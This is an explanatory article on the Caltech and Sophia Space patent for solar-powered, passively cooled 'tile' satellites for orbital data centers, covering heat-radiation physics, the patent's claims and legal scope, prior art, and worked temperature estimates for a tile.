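# The Caltech and Sophia Space cooling patent for orbital data centers

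## What was announced, and why cooling is hard in space

An orbital data center is a group of solar-powered computers on satellites, used for storage or artificial intelligence (AI) work. Companies have flown small prototypes, but nobody has flown a large one. A common engineering objection is that computers produce a lot of heat, and space has no air or water to carry it away.

On 30 July 2026 the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the startup Sophia Space announced a US patent on a design that they say deals with this objection. The basic unit is a flat panel, or tile. Solar cells cover the side that faces the Sun, computer chips sit behind them, and the dark side is a radiator, which gets rid of heat by emitting infrared light. The design has no pump or fan.

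### The announcement and the parties

Caltech and Sophia Space jointly own the patent, which dates from 14 July, according to the company's announcement as it appears in Pipeline's *New Patent for Space-Based Data Centers*. A patent gives its owners rights over a design, but patent examiners do not build the design to test whether it stays cool.

The announcement also included a new agreement for Sophia Space to sponsor Caltech research on large, light structures that unfold in orbit and on ways of managing their heat, so the owners regard both subjects as unfinished. *AI data centres in space?*, a New York Times story republished by the Malaysian paper The Star, reports that the owners say the system could help them launch data centers by the early 2030s.

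Sophia Space is a company in Pasadena, California. Leon Alkalai, its chief technology officer, founded it in June 2023 after 32 years at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA center that Caltech manages and that builds many of the agency's robotic spacecraft. His co-founder, Rob DeMillo, is chief executive. By November 2026 the company had raised a little over $22 million and had a financing agreement for up to $300 million more, according to ServerNews' *Sophia Space запустила на спутниках Kepler ПО для орбитальных вычислений* (2026).

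The idea grew out of Caltech's Space Solar Power Project, which set out to collect solar energy in orbit and beam it to the ground, and which demonstrated wireless power transmission from space in 2023. Alkalai and his colleagues, working in an internal JPL research program, proposed instead to use the power where the satellite collects it and send down only data. A University of Pennsylvania proposal for a different design, *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025), also argues that sending data to and from orbit is safer and wastes less energy than beaming megawatts to Earth.

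Sophia Space calls its version of the tile TILE, short for Thermal Integrated LEO Edge (LEO is low Earth orbit). It measures one meter by one meter by one centimeter, according to AIAA's *Space-based Data Centers Patent Obtained by Sophia Space, Caltech* (2026), and carries four processors. To get one into space, the company needs a satellite bus, the part of a satellite that supplies power, pointing, propulsion and communications to whatever it carries. In June the company chose Apex, a satellite manufacturer founded in 2022, to supply a Nova bus for a demonstration in 2027 (Sophia Space, 2026). Apex does not launch rockets, so another company will have to launch the satellite.

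### Why put computers in orbit

The attraction of orbital data centers is mostly power. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to every square meter that faces it, with no clouds and, in the right orbit, hardly any night. On the ground, electricity is getting harder to get. The Energy Department projects that data centers will account for up to 12 percent of US electricity demand by 2028, according to *Data Centers in Space* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which studies technology for Congress.

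The case for orbital data centers also involves water and land. The published patent application, *Space-Based Data Centers* (2025), supports its case with a figure of 175 billion gallons of water used by US data centers in 2021. People are also increasingly unwilling to live near these buildings. *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges* (Pan, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. Data centers in orbit would avoid local zoning but would still be regulated. Between January and April 2026, the Federal Communications Commission received three applications from US companies for large constellations of data center satellites.

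Whether the move would help the environment is less clear. The startup Starcloud estimates that an orbital data center would produce a tenth of the carbon emissions of a gas-powered one on land. Researchers at Saarland University calculated about ten times the emissions of a data center on Earth, once they included rocket launches and hardware burning up on reentry. Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound* reported both figures. They are too far apart to support a case for orbit based on carbon yet.

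Computers in orbit also have a more modest use that doesn't require them to be better than computers on the ground. Observation satellites collect far more data than they can send to Earth. A computer in orbit can sort through the data and transmit only the useful parts, which engineers call edge computing. Sophia Space intends to sell its tiles for this work first, and GAO thinks small data centers of this kind may be closer to maturity than large ones for training AI models.

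### Where the heat goes

A chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off, and each switch pushes a little electric charge through material that resists it, which produces heat. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, because the computer does almost no mechanical work and only a tiny share of the energy leaves as radio or laser signals. Angeris (2026), in *Cooling in space*, describes a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, as in effect a heater that also computes. A satellite with 1,000 watts of computing therefore has to lose about 1,000 watts of heat continuously, or its temperature rises until the chips fail.

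Heat can travel by conduction through a solid, by convection in a moving fluid such as air or water, or by radiation as infrared light. Data centers on the ground rely on convection, using fans and pumps to carry heat from the chips to the outside. A satellite can still move heat internally, through its structure or in fluid-filled closed pipes, but because it is surrounded by vacuum, it can only release that heat by radiation. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot because its vacuum also blocks conduction and convection.

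Pan says the cold of space, about −270 °C, does little to cool a data center because there is no cold material for it to touch. Promoters often cite that temperature, and it does help somewhat, because an empty sky sends almost no heat back.

How much a surface radiates follows from the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the radiated power in watts, A is the area in square meters, and T is the absolute temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is low for polished metal and high for most paints. One square meter of surface at 27 °C, or 300 kelvins, with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 413 watts.

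That is less than a third of the sunlight that falls on a square meter in the same orbit, and it doesn't subtract the heat a radiator absorbs from the Earth's infrared glow and from sunlight the Earth reflects. The satellite sheds only the difference between the heat its radiator emits and the heat it absorbs, and any heat left over warms the structure.

A hotter radiator sheds more heat from the same area, because the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Warming the radiator from 27 °C to 57 °C raises its output by almost half. But the chips have to be at least as hot as the radiator that cools them, and they leak more current and make more errors as they warm up.

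### Is the area the problem?

Pan and Angeris both estimate radiator size and reach opposite conclusions. Pan uses Starcloud's figure of 633 watts per square meter for a radiator that emits from both faces at around 20 °C, and calculates that a 1-megawatt data center would need about 1,600 square meters of radiator. That is roughly the area of a hockey rink, for a facility a thousandth the size of the largest ones on Earth. Angeris assumes solar panels that yield 150 watts per square meter and a radiator at about 57 °C, and calculates that the radiator would take up only 22 percent of the area behind the panels. He concludes that cooling is quite feasible.

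These numbers hardly conflict. At 150 watts per square meter, a 1-megawatt satellite needs about 6,700 square meters of solar panels, so Pan's hockey rink is about a quarter of the size of the solar array the satellite would need anyway. Angeris's estimate counts only the electricity, but most of the sunlight that strikes a solar panel never becomes electricity. The panel absorbs part of that remaining sunlight as heat, right next to the computers if they are mounted on its back. Still, radiating area alone does not rule the idea out.

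Pan's better argument is about getting the heat to the radiator. He rejects using the back of the solar array as a radiator, partly because heat would have to travel from the GPUs to the far edges of a very large sheet. A sheet thick enough to conduct heat that far would be heavy, and therefore expensive to launch.

The tile is meant to shorten the distance heat travels from chip to radiator. Instead of gathering the chips in one box, the inventors spread them over the whole panel, so that each sits close to its own piece of radiator. Pan acknowledges that spreading GPUs out makes cooling easier, but says it also makes fast connections between them harder and means that every chip needs its own radiation shield. The tile may well ease the cooling problem while making others worse, and a fair judgment of the patent has to include those.

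GAO calls cooling unproven at the scale an orbital data center would need. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* says cooling is more tractable than people commonly assume, but concedes that no radiator with the performance it describes has flown at that scale.

### Passive and active cooling

Passive cooling uses no pump, fan or compressor. The textbook *Space Vehicle Design, Second Edition* lists paints, insulating blankets, fins and heat pipes among the passive methods. A heat pipe is a sealed tube that moves heat without electricity. Liquid inside it boils at the hot end, condenses at the cold end and returns along a wick. Active cooling uses a powered machine to move a fluid or pump heat. The International Space Station circulates ammonia through loops that feed radiator wings, which weigh about 7 metric tons and reject 70 kilowatts.

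The stricter definition in the University of Hawaii's *Thermal Control* also excludes anything that needs electricity or control logic. By that standard, a TILE is not wholly passive. It uses some of its power to keep batteries and memory warm, as Aerospace America reported, and the company's software is supposed to shift work between tiles to even out their temperatures. The distinction is mostly about wording, because the heat from the processors would still leave without a pump.

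DeMillo makes a larger claim for the approach. Without a heat pump, he told Via Satellite (*Sophia Space Raises $7M, Selects Apex Space Bus for Orbital Compute Demo*, 2026), the server is lighter and most of the power goes to computing, "rather than half going toward cooling." The size of the saving depends on which cooling system he has in mind. A heat pump, like a refrigerator, moves heat from a cooler place to a hotter one, which can take a great deal of power. A pump that only circulates warm liquid to a radiator needs much less. Bargatin and colleagues' design uses small circulating pumps, with water, to cool about 2 kilowatts of electronics per unit. Compared with a system like that, a passive one would save far less than half the power, and the case for the tile would rest more on weight and on having fewer parts that can break.

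### The dawn-dusk orbit

A tile needs one side in sunlight and the other in the dark as much of the time as possible. In most low orbits, a satellite passes through the Earth's shadow about every 90 minutes. A dawn-dusk orbit mostly avoids the shadow by following the line between day and night, roughly over the poles.

The line between day and night moves as the Earth goes around the Sun, so the orbit has to turn with it by just under one degree a day. This can happen without fuel because the Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the bulge's extra pull slowly swivels a tilted orbit. With the right combination of height and tilt, the orbit keeps pace with the Sun and is called sun-synchronous. A flat satellite can then keep its solar cells toward the Sun all year while its radiator faces away, with the Earth off to one side and not filling the radiator's view.

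In the patent application, the inventors favor an altitude of about 800 kilometers, where they expect little drag, little traffic and low radiation. A satellite there would be in sunlight nearly all year, but not all year. Bargatin and colleagues put the lowest dawn-dusk orbit with no shadow at about 1,600 kilometers. At 800 kilometers, the tilt of the Earth's axis brings the satellite into shadow on each orbit for part of the year, so a tile needs batteries and must withstand some swings in temperature.

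### The claims to test

Sophia Space claims that passive cooling is enough for AI chips, and DeMillo told an audience in January that cooling servers in orbit is not a concern. The company also claims that its design scales. Alkalai told GeekWire that feeding all of a satellite's heat into one central system becomes "almost impossible" beyond a certain size, and that tiles avoid this problem.

The company also calls the system "cost competitive" with data centers on Earth, though Alkalai told GeekWire earlier in the year that he did not expect to compete with them for the next 10 or 20 years. The timeline runs from a single demonstration in 2027 to working data centers in the early 2030s.

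No TILE has flown. As of late November 2026, Sophia Space has only its software in orbit, the Sophia Orbital Operating System (SOOS), which runs on data-relay satellites owned by another company, Kepler. This can show that the software runs in space, but not how hot a TILE gets.

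## Reading the patent: what it describes and what it protects

No TILE is in orbit to measure, so the fullest public account of the design is the patent application, which the US Patent and Trademark Office published in April 2025 as US 2025/0108938. The office issued the patent as No. 12,679,564. The description and claims discussed below come from the application. The issued claims may cover less, because examiners often make applicants narrow their claims before grant.

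### From the sunlit side to the dark side

The tile is a sandwich. In *Space-Based Data Centers*, the inventors stack the layers in this order, starting from the Sun:

1. Solar cells, across the whole sunlit face.
2. A thermal break, which is a gap between two sheets of Kapton, a heat-resistant plastic film. Each sheet is 7 microns thick, about a tenth of the width of a hair, and flexible supports hold the two apart.
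3. A circuit board with the processors, memory and power converters, side by side so that the tile stays thin.
4. A heat spreader, which touches every part that gives off much heat and conducts that heat sideways.
5. An aluminum radiator, on the dark face.

The thermal break shields the chips from the heat of the solar cells, which turn only about a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. The inventors expect the cells' surface to reach about 100 °C or more. They call the gap an "air gap," but in orbit it would hold no air, so heat could cross it only through the supports or as infrared light from one sheet to the other. They also allow for insulation in the gap. Either way, the chips stay cooler, but the solar cells run hotter because they have to lose nearly all their heat from the front, and hotter cells produce less electricity.

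The application suggests pyrolytic graphite for the heat spreader, a form of carbon that conducts heat very well along the sheet but much less well through it. It also lists heat pipes and microfluidics, which uses liquid in very small channels and usually needs a pump. The application therefore allows for actively cooled tiles, although Sophia Space advertises the design as having no pump.

The inventors give the radiator the least attention. It can be aluminum cladding or the outer surface of the heat spreader, and they specify no coating. Bare aluminum has a low emissivity, so a working tile would need paint or some other finish to radiate well. An engineer could easily add one, but details like this determine how hot a tile gets.

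A server module, the free-flying spacecraft built from tiles, is 60 meters on a side and has to fold up to fit inside a rocket. The circuit boards are therefore flexible enough to roll, and the spreader and radiator either bend or come in segments. Breaks between segments would interrupt the flow of heat. That matters little if each chip's heat leaves through the patch of radiator beneath it, but a hot tile couldn't pass much heat to a cool neighbor. Alkalai seems content with that. He told GeekWire that the tiles would share only data, over optical fiber, with "no power, no thermal, no copper wires."

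### Compute and support tiles

Besides processors, a data center in orbit needs network switches to move data and batteries for when the Earth blocks the Sun. The inventors put processors and memory in compute tiles, and switches and a battery in separate support tiles. A support tile has the same layers as a compute tile, including its own solar cells and radiator. The inventors suggest printing its battery from polymer.

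They also describe the same division within a single tile, which has four quarters, or quads. Three are compute quads, each with a processor board and memory, and the fourth is a support quad with the switches, communications and energy storage.

The smaller scale fits better with what Alkalai now says. If only separate support tiles had batteries, power would have to pass between tiles through copper wires whenever the satellite went into shadow. A tile with its own support quad can run on its own battery.

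The drawback of this arrangement is that a quarter of the area does no computing. On the ground, operators can put switches and batteries wherever there is room, but here they take up sunlit area, which is scarce on a satellite. The solar cells above a support quad collect as much power as the others, and the inventors don't say whether the compute quads could use the surplus.

### The power example

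The inventors work through one example using the Qualcomm AI 100, a processor card for running trained AI models. It performs up to 200 trillion integer operations per second, draws 25 watts and takes up 51 square centimeters. They calculate that powering it would take 817 square centimeters of solar cells, so the card covers only about 6 percent of that area. The rest is free for memory, other parts and cooling, but the heat spreader has to carry heat from the card to an area 16 times as large.

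They then assume that the solar cells supply 259 watts and divide it up:

259 W ÷ 4 quads ≈ 64 W per quad

64 W × 0.8 conversion efficiency ≈ 51 W for processors

51 W ÷ 25 W ≈ 2 processors per quad

The example's three compute quads have six processors in total. Sophia Space's own TILE has four, so the company has already moved away from the example. The inventors say that chips from Intel, Nvidia or others would also work. The 13 watts that each quad loses in conversion become heat in the power converters, and the radiator has to remove that heat along with the heat from the chips.

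The arithmetic is correct, but two processors need 50 of the 51 watts, which leaves only one watt for memory. The example also falls short of the application's headline figure of about 600 exa-operations per second for a 100-megawatt data center (an exa-operation is a billion billion operations). Dividing 100 megawatts by 259 watts gives about 386,000 tiles. With six Qualcomm chips on each, they would reach about 460 exa-operations per second. Reaching 600 would take eight chips per tile, which would leave no quad for support. A more efficient chip would close the gap, but the headline figure looks like a round estimate made before anyone set aside space for switches and batteries.

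### How big is a tile?

Reports disagree about the tile's dimensions. AIAA gives one meter by one meter by one centimeter. Other press accounts give a depth of a few centimeters, which affects packing and stiffness but not power. *Sophia Space wins a patent for cool orbital data centers* (Boyle, 2026) differs most, describing "4-inch-square modular tiles" with four processors each.

The 4-inch figure can't be right. A square of that size has an area of about 0.01 square meters and would catch about 14 watts of sunlight. The application's solar cells yield about 306 watts per square meter (25 watts from 817 square centimeters), so a 4-inch tile would have about 3 watts of electricity for four processors, while four of the Qualcomm chips need 100 watts. Boyle evidently noticed the error, because the figure is absent from his GeekWire article and from the later text on his blog, Cosmic Log,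 where an older post calls the tiles "tabletop-sized."

A tabletop-sized tile is consistent with the application. At 306 watts per square meter, a tile that supplies 259 watts would need about 0.85 square meters of solar cells, which is a square 92 centimeters on a side. One meter on a side is therefore the size to use in calculations about the tile.

### What claim 1 covers

A patent's description explains the invention, but the claims at the end determine what the owners can stop others from doing. To infringe a patent, a product generally has to contain every element of at least one claim. A claim with more elements is narrower, because a competitor can avoid infringing it by leaving any one of them out.

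Claim 1 is the application's only independent claim. The other 19 each add something to it or to one another. The list below gives each element of claim 1 and a type of design that would seem not to meet it.

| Element of claim 1 | A design without it |
|---|---|
| Several server modules, built for deployment in space | One satellite working alone |
| Communication between modules, so that they form one data center | Satellites that exchange data only with the ground |
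| A command subsystem that adapts when the number of modules changes | A group with a fixed number of members |
| Tiles in a flat array, with solar cells on one surface and radiator panels on the other | A box of servers with separate solar wings and radiators |
| Electronics spread sideways in a layer between the two | Chips around the edge of a solar panel |
| Each component takes power from nearby solar cells and gives its heat to the panel beneath it | A central power supply, or a coolant loop to a distant radiator |
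| Some tiles with processors and memory, others with network switches and energy storage | Tiles for computing only, with the switches and batteries elsewhere |

Claim 1, the broadest, covers tiles that have neither a heat spreader nor a thermal break, the two parts that do most to keep the chips cool. The heat spreader first appears in claim 2, the graphite and heat pipes in claims 3 and 4, and the thermal break in claim 8. Claim 1 also sets no temperature limit, gives no figure for heat per square meter, and does not rule out pumps.

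The Star called this a patent for a cooling system, which is somewhat inaccurate. Claim 1 covers an architecture, meaning which components sit next to each other in a flat satellite and how the satellites join together. Sophia Space (2026) gave the patent's title as *Space-Based Data Centers* and used the word "architectures" in its release, which is a fairer description than most of the headlines gave.

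Leaving the heat spreader out of claim 1 is good drafting, since otherwise a rival could avoid the claim by moving the heat another way. Nebula's *Google patents satellite module with built-in AI chip and solar cooling* reproduces a narrower first claim, which covers only modules with heat pipes. But claim 1 gives an engineer very little help in judging whether the tile stays cool.

The last row of the table makes it unclear whether the claims cover Sophia Space's own product. If every TILE has three compute quads and a support quad, then all the tiles are alike, and there is no separate group of support tiles. But "tile" in the claims can probably mean what the description calls a quad, since claim 20 has groups of three compute tiles and one support tile, the same ratio as the quads. A court might accept that reading, though a defendant would dispute it.

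The first row matters more in the near term. The 2027 demonstration will carry one tile with four GPUs on one satellite. That would fall outside claim 1 as worded in the application, because the claim requires several modules working as one data center. The law firm Knobbe Martens describes the granted patent as one for a data center "with orbital server modules," so this requirement apparently remained after examination.

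### Dates, inventors and the government's rights

The inventors filed a provisional application, *Space Server Farms*, on 3 October 2023. A provisional application secures an early filing date, but the patent office does not examine it, and the applicant has a year to file a full one. They filed theirs on 3 October 2024, the last day, and the patent issued on 14 July 2026. US patents normally last 20 years from the full filing, so this one should run until late 2044 if the owners pay the fees. If the company's first data centers work in the early 2030s, it would have a little over a decade to earn money from them under the patent.

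Pipeline lists seven inventors: John Brophy, Jonathan Sauder, Timothy McElrath and Douglas Sheldon of JPL; Don Hunter, who has retired from JPL; Sergio Pellegrino, a professor at Caltech; and Alkalai. In the company's release, Brophy praised the design as an example of how JPL, Caltech and industry can solve hard problems together. Alkalai told GeekWire that all the inventors hold equity in Sophia Space. This is normal for a university spinoff, but it means that neither Brophy nor the other inventors are independent judges of the tile.

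The application also has a statement that NASA supported the work through JPL and that the government "has certain rights in the invention." Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities can own what they invent with federal money, and in return the government gets a royalty-free license to use the invention or have contractors use it on its behalf. NASA or the Space Force could in principle hire another manufacturer to build tiles for a government satellite, and Sophia Space could not use this patent to stop them.

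That limit matters because defense agencies are among the customers the company hopes for, but it is smaller than it sounds because a license to the patent would not include the company's software or manufacturing methods. The law firm Sterne Kessler says space companies may do better to keep some things secret than to patent them, and lists manufacturing tolerances, formulas for the materials that join chips to radiators, and calibration data from orbit. For a tile, those could easily be worth more than the layout.

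The government also has "march-in" rights. If the owners fail to bring the invention into practical use, the funding agency can require them to license it to someone who will. Agencies have hardly ever tried this, and they have little reason to try it here because Sophia Space has a flight booked for 2027. Sterne Kessler adds that the exact obligations depend on the funding agreement.

Caltech and Sophia Space own the patent jointly, and by default US law lets each co-owner use and license a patent without the other's permission. Caltech could therefore license the design to a competitor of Sophia Space unless the two have agreed otherwise, which they very likely have. Sterne Kessler advises partners in such ventures to agree on licensing and enforcement in writing at the start.

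### What the grant shows

An examiner compares the claims with earlier patents and publications, and grants the patent if the invention seems new, useful and not obvious. The description must also explain the invention well enough for a skilled engineer to make it. The examiner judges all this from documents, and a challenger can still dispute the patent's validity later.

The patent application contains no test results, and the 259 watts is an assumption. The only temperature it includes is an estimate of 100 °C for the solar cells; the inventors give none for the chips or the radiator. Alkalai's account of the discovery also describes only a calculation, though that is a good way to begin. He told GeekWire that the "eureka moment" came when the team compared the incoming sunlight with the power for the chips and the outgoing heat, and found that the "basic math" worked.

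Sterne Kessler's general view is that companies in this field will get the most durable patents by tying their claims to "specific, tested engineering solutions" rather than to the broad idea of a data center in space. Claim 1 falls between the two. It is much more specific than the patent's title, since most proposed orbital data centers have no sandwich of this kind, but nobody has yet flown the arrangement it describes.

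A patent lets its owners exclude others from the claimed design, but it doesn't give them the right to build it themselves. Another company's patent on, say, folding structures or laser links could still block them.

### Does a US patent reach into orbit?

A US patent applies to making, using or selling the invention in the United States, and Knobbe Martens warns that this makes activity in space hard to police. Congress partly addressed the problem with the Patents in Space Act of 1990. MBHB explains in *These Are Not the Droids You're Looking For (They're Registered in Panama)* that the act extends US patent law to inventions on space objects under US jurisdiction. A country generally has jurisdiction over the satellites it registers, so US patents can apply to a data center on satellites registered in the United States.

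MBHB's title is a joke about a loophole in the patent's protection. A competitor that builds its satellites abroad and registers them in another country could probably copy the tile without infringing the US patent, even if the satellites pass over California several times a day. The owners would need foreign patents to stop it.

Knobbe Martens recommends that inventors write claims to cover what happens on the ground, such as the modules a company assembles before launch. The application does this fairly well. It claims modules "configured to be deployed in space," and a set of finished modules in a US factory might already fit those words. The main American competitors would therefore have trouble avoiding the claim just by registering their satellites in another country.

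### Where the design came from

The tile's forerunner at Caltech was the Space Solar Power Project, which Pellegrino led with two other professors. A 2013 donation from the Donald and Brigitte Bren Foundation funded it. The project needed very large, very light sheets that could fold to fit inside a rocket. The data center design keeps the sheet and the solar cells but replaces the microwave transmitters with computers and a radiator.

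The application draws on earlier work for the folding, citing two patents by Pellegrino and colleagues on compactible space structures. The folding is probably the best-developed part of the design, although the power project never unfolded anything close to 60 meters across in orbit.

The team turned to computing in a JPL program for what the company's release calls "high-risk, high-reward concepts," outside the laboratory's regular missions. Alkalai says that the original research predates ChatGPT's arrival in 2022, and that demand for AI then made the company's "reason to exist" skyrocket. A power satellite sends much of its electricity away as microwaves, but a computing satellite turns nearly all of it into heat on board. The old project could therefore supply the structure, but the team needed a new cooling design.

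### Server Sky

The basic idea of a thin sheet that collects sunlight, computes and cools itself is older than the JPL work. Keith Lofstrom was already writing about it in 2009. *Server Sky* (Lofstrom, dated 2021 in the journal's online archive) proposed satellites that weigh 7 grams each. Each is mostly a 6-inch solar cell, 100 microns thick, with processor, memory and radio chips around its edges. Thousands would fly in formations about 100 meters across, at an altitude of 6,400 kilometers.

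Lofstrom's satellites would have no thrusters. Sunlight exerts a very slight pressure, and he planned to steer with shutters that change how much light they let through. Each formation would act as one large antenna and send thousands of radio beams to the ground at once. He estimated that a single satellite would replace 25 watts of generation, cooling and power conversion on Earth.

His later design was more like a tile in one respect. *Version 6 Thinsat Details*, a page on his project's site, describes a satellite weighing about 5 grams and about 70 microns thick, made mostly of aluminum, with a back that faces away from the sun.

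Lofstrom and the Caltech group share the central insight that a chip with its own small patches of solar cell and radiator doesn't need a cooling system. They differ on how to connect the pieces. Lofstrom's satellites fly separately and communicate by radio, so losing one matters very little, but fast connections are difficult. The Caltech design uses optical fiber to join thousands of tiles into one structure, which has to unfold and hold its shape.

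Server Sky probably doesn't threaten the patent by itself. To show that a claim is not new, a challenger needs one earlier publication that contains every element. In Lofstrom's abstract, the chips are at the edges, while claim 1 has a layer of electronics between solar cells and radiators. The abstract also has no division into compute and support tiles. A challenger would have a better chance arguing that the design was obvious, because that argument could combine Server Sky with other work, such as Caltech's own earlier solar power papers. The inventors can't claim, and don't need to claim, the general idea of spreading computers thinly behind solar cells.

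### Licensing and rivals

Alkalai says he would like others to use the design. "Protecting your IP is not only to deny, it's also to enable," he told GeekWire, and he suggested that licensing TILE could become a business in its own right. He also expects the architecture to eventually become the standard for orbital data centers.

He doesn't think the best-known competitors infringe. His reason is that SpaceX's planned Starmind network and Starcloud's satellites don't appear to use passive cooling. His conclusion may well be right, but the reason is a little off, because claim 1 doesn't require passive cooling. Infringement depends on whether a rival spreads its chips between solar cells and radiators and gives each chip local power and local cooling. A flat array of tiles built this way would fall within the claim even with a small pump in each tile, while a box of servers cooled by heat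 pipes alone would fall outside it.

If Alkalai is right about SpaceX and Starcloud, the patent will not slow either of them down, because a rival that can cool its satellites with a pump has no reason to pay for a license. The patent becomes valuable only if their designs have problems at larger sizes, as he predicts, and they then want to switch to tiles.

Investors seem to take a similar view. SLI, an aerospace leasing venture in Washington, has agreed on the $300 million framework to finance ten Sophia Space satellites, which would use what Cosmic Log calls the "patented TILE technology." But the framework is a non-binding letter of support, and SLI would release the money in stages, as Sophia Space meets development and launch milestones and finally shows that the network performs as agreed in orbit.

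## Calculating how hot a tile gets

Alkalai's "basic math" is simple enough to redo. A tile settles at the temperature where it loses heat as fast as it gains it, and most of the inputs needed to calculate that temperature are public. The temperatures below are estimates from those inputs, except where a source is named.

NASA, in its guide to thermal control for small satellites, writes the balance roughly like this:

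direct sunlight + reflected sunlight + the planet's infrared + heat made on board = heat stored + heat radiated

Once its temperature is steady, a tile stores no additional heat. A solar-powered tile also has no heat source of its own, because its chips release only energy that the solar cells took from sunlight. Each watt of electricity therefore reduces the heat the front must shed by one watt and increases the heat the back must shed by the same amount.

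### Assumptions

- The tile is one meter square, as AIAA gives it, and faces the Sun squarely from a dawn-dusk orbit at 800 kilometers.
- Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, the figure that SpaceWar uses, and the front absorbs 90 percent of it.
- The solar cells produce the 259 watts in *Space-Based Data Centers*. The inventors don't tie that number to a tile area, so pairing it with one square meter is a guess, though a reasonable one.
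- All 259 watts become heat in the electronics, behind the thermal break.
- Both outer faces have an emissivity of 0.9. That is ordinary for a painted surface. The thermal model in *Modular Astrobiological Experiments (MAEx) payload for autonomous biological monitoring* (2026), a paper about a small biology satellite payload, uses 0.924.
- Each face has one temperature all over. A real chip would be hotter than the radiator behind it.

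### The sunlit face

The front absorbs 1,225 watts and turns 259 of them into electricity:

1,361 W × 0.9 ≈ 1,225 W

1,225 W − 259 W = 966 W

If the thermal break is perfect, the remaining 966 watts can leave only from the front. Rearranging the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the temperature at which one square meter radiates that much:

T⁴ = 966 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)

T ≈ 371 K, or 98 °C

The application gives the surface temperature of the cells as approximately 100 °C or more. The inventors probably did a similar calculation, in which case they also assumed that almost no heat gets through to the back.

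Solar cells produce less electricity when hot, so whether a tile can generate the application's 259 watts at this temperature depends on the type of cell. Reaching that figure requires converting 19 percent of the sunlight to electricity. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) compares several cell types for a very similar design. Its thin crystalline silicon cell falls from 20 percent efficiency at 25 °C to about 15.5 percent at 85 °C. If efficiency kept falling at the same rate, the cell would produce a little under 200 watts at 98 °C, well short of the application's figure. The gallium arsenide cells now on the International Space Station should still be 27 percent efficient at 87 °C, so 259 watts is achievable, but not with the cheapest cells.

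### The dark face

The radiator has only the chips' 259 watts to shed:

T⁴ = 259 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)

T ≈ 267 K, or −6 °C

That would be the answer far from any planet. At 800 kilometers the Earth is very close, filling a circle about 125 degrees wide, and it glows in the infrared. A tile in a dawn-dusk orbit sits edge-on to the Earth, so each face sees half of that circle, mostly at a slant. The geometry gives a view factor of 0.22, meaning that each square meter of the face receives 22 percent of what a square meter of the Earth emits. With an assumed average emission of 240 watts per square meter, the radiator absorbs:

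240 W × 0.22 × 0.9 ≈ 47 W

A coating can't make a tile radiate heat better without also making it absorb more infrared from the Earth. As NASA explains, the infrared emissivity of a surface sets both.

The radiator now has to shed 306 watts, and it warms to 5 °C. The front absorbs about the same amount from its half of the Earth and rises to 102 °C.

The Earth reflects around a third of the sunlight that reaches it (the biology payload's model uses 34 percent). The dark face of a tile above the line between day and night receives very little of this light for most of the year, because it overlooks the Earth's night side.

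Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin, who cite the Sophia Space application, provide the closest independent check. For a panel at 1,000 kilometers with near-perfect insulation, they calculate temperatures of about 87 °C at the front and 22 °C at the back. Their cells convert more of the sunlight to electricity, so less heat stays at the front and more goes into the chips. They count only 24 watts of infrared from the Earth, but the geometry above gives about 43 watts at that height. Correcting this would warm their radiator by around three degrees, which is not an important difference.

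A TILE's need to heat its batteries and memory is also consistent with a cold radiator, since a design that was struggling with heat would be unlikely to include heaters. DeMillo says 92 percent of the power is left for computing, according to Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $10M for Build Orbital Data Center Tech*. The split doesn't affect the radiator's temperature, because each watt ends up as heat whether a heater or a processor uses it.

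### With and without the thermal break

Suppose the manufacturer left out the thermal break and bonded the solar cells straight to the electronics. The tile would then be a single slab that absorbs 1,225 watts of sunlight and radiates from both faces:

T⁴ = 1,225 ÷ (2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)

T ≈ 331 K, or 58 °C

Infrared from the Earth on both faces raises this to 64 °C. The cells' efficiency does not affect the result, because the electricity they generate turns back into heat inside the same slab.

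So the break separates one warm slab into a very hot front and a cool back. How well it does that depends on a detail that the application leaves open. An empty gap stops conduction but not infrared, which two large facing surfaces exchange at this rate per square meter:

q = σ × (T₁⁴ − T₂⁴) ÷ (1/ε₁ + 1/ε₂ − 1)

T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the hot and cold surfaces, and ε₁ and ε₂ are their emissivities. Low emissivity on either surface makes the denominator large, which makes the leak small.

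The application mentions no coating for the Kapton sheets on either side of the gap. Plastics generally radiate well, so 0.8 is a fair assumption for the emissivity of bare film with the cells or the circuit board behind it. A thin layer of aluminum on the film would lower this to about 0.05, also an assumed value. Heat leaking across the gap cools the front and warms the back, so the two temperatures must be solved together. The results below include infrared from the Earth but ignore the supports.

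| Thermal break | Heat crossing to the back | Solar cells | Radiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 W | 102 °C | 5 °C |
| Gap, both films coated | 19 W | 100 °C | 9 °C |
| Gap, one film coated | 35 W | 99 °C | 13 °C |
| Gap, both films bare | 211 W | 81 °C | 44 °C |
| None | not applicable | 64 °C | 64 °C |

With bare films, the radiator has to shed nearly as much stray heat from the solar cells as heat from the chips, so an empty gap alone insulates poorly. Coating one of the two films removes most of this stray heat, and manufacturers of spacecraft insulation already sell aluminum-coated Kapton by the roll. The missing coating looks like an omission from the application rather than a flaw in the idea.

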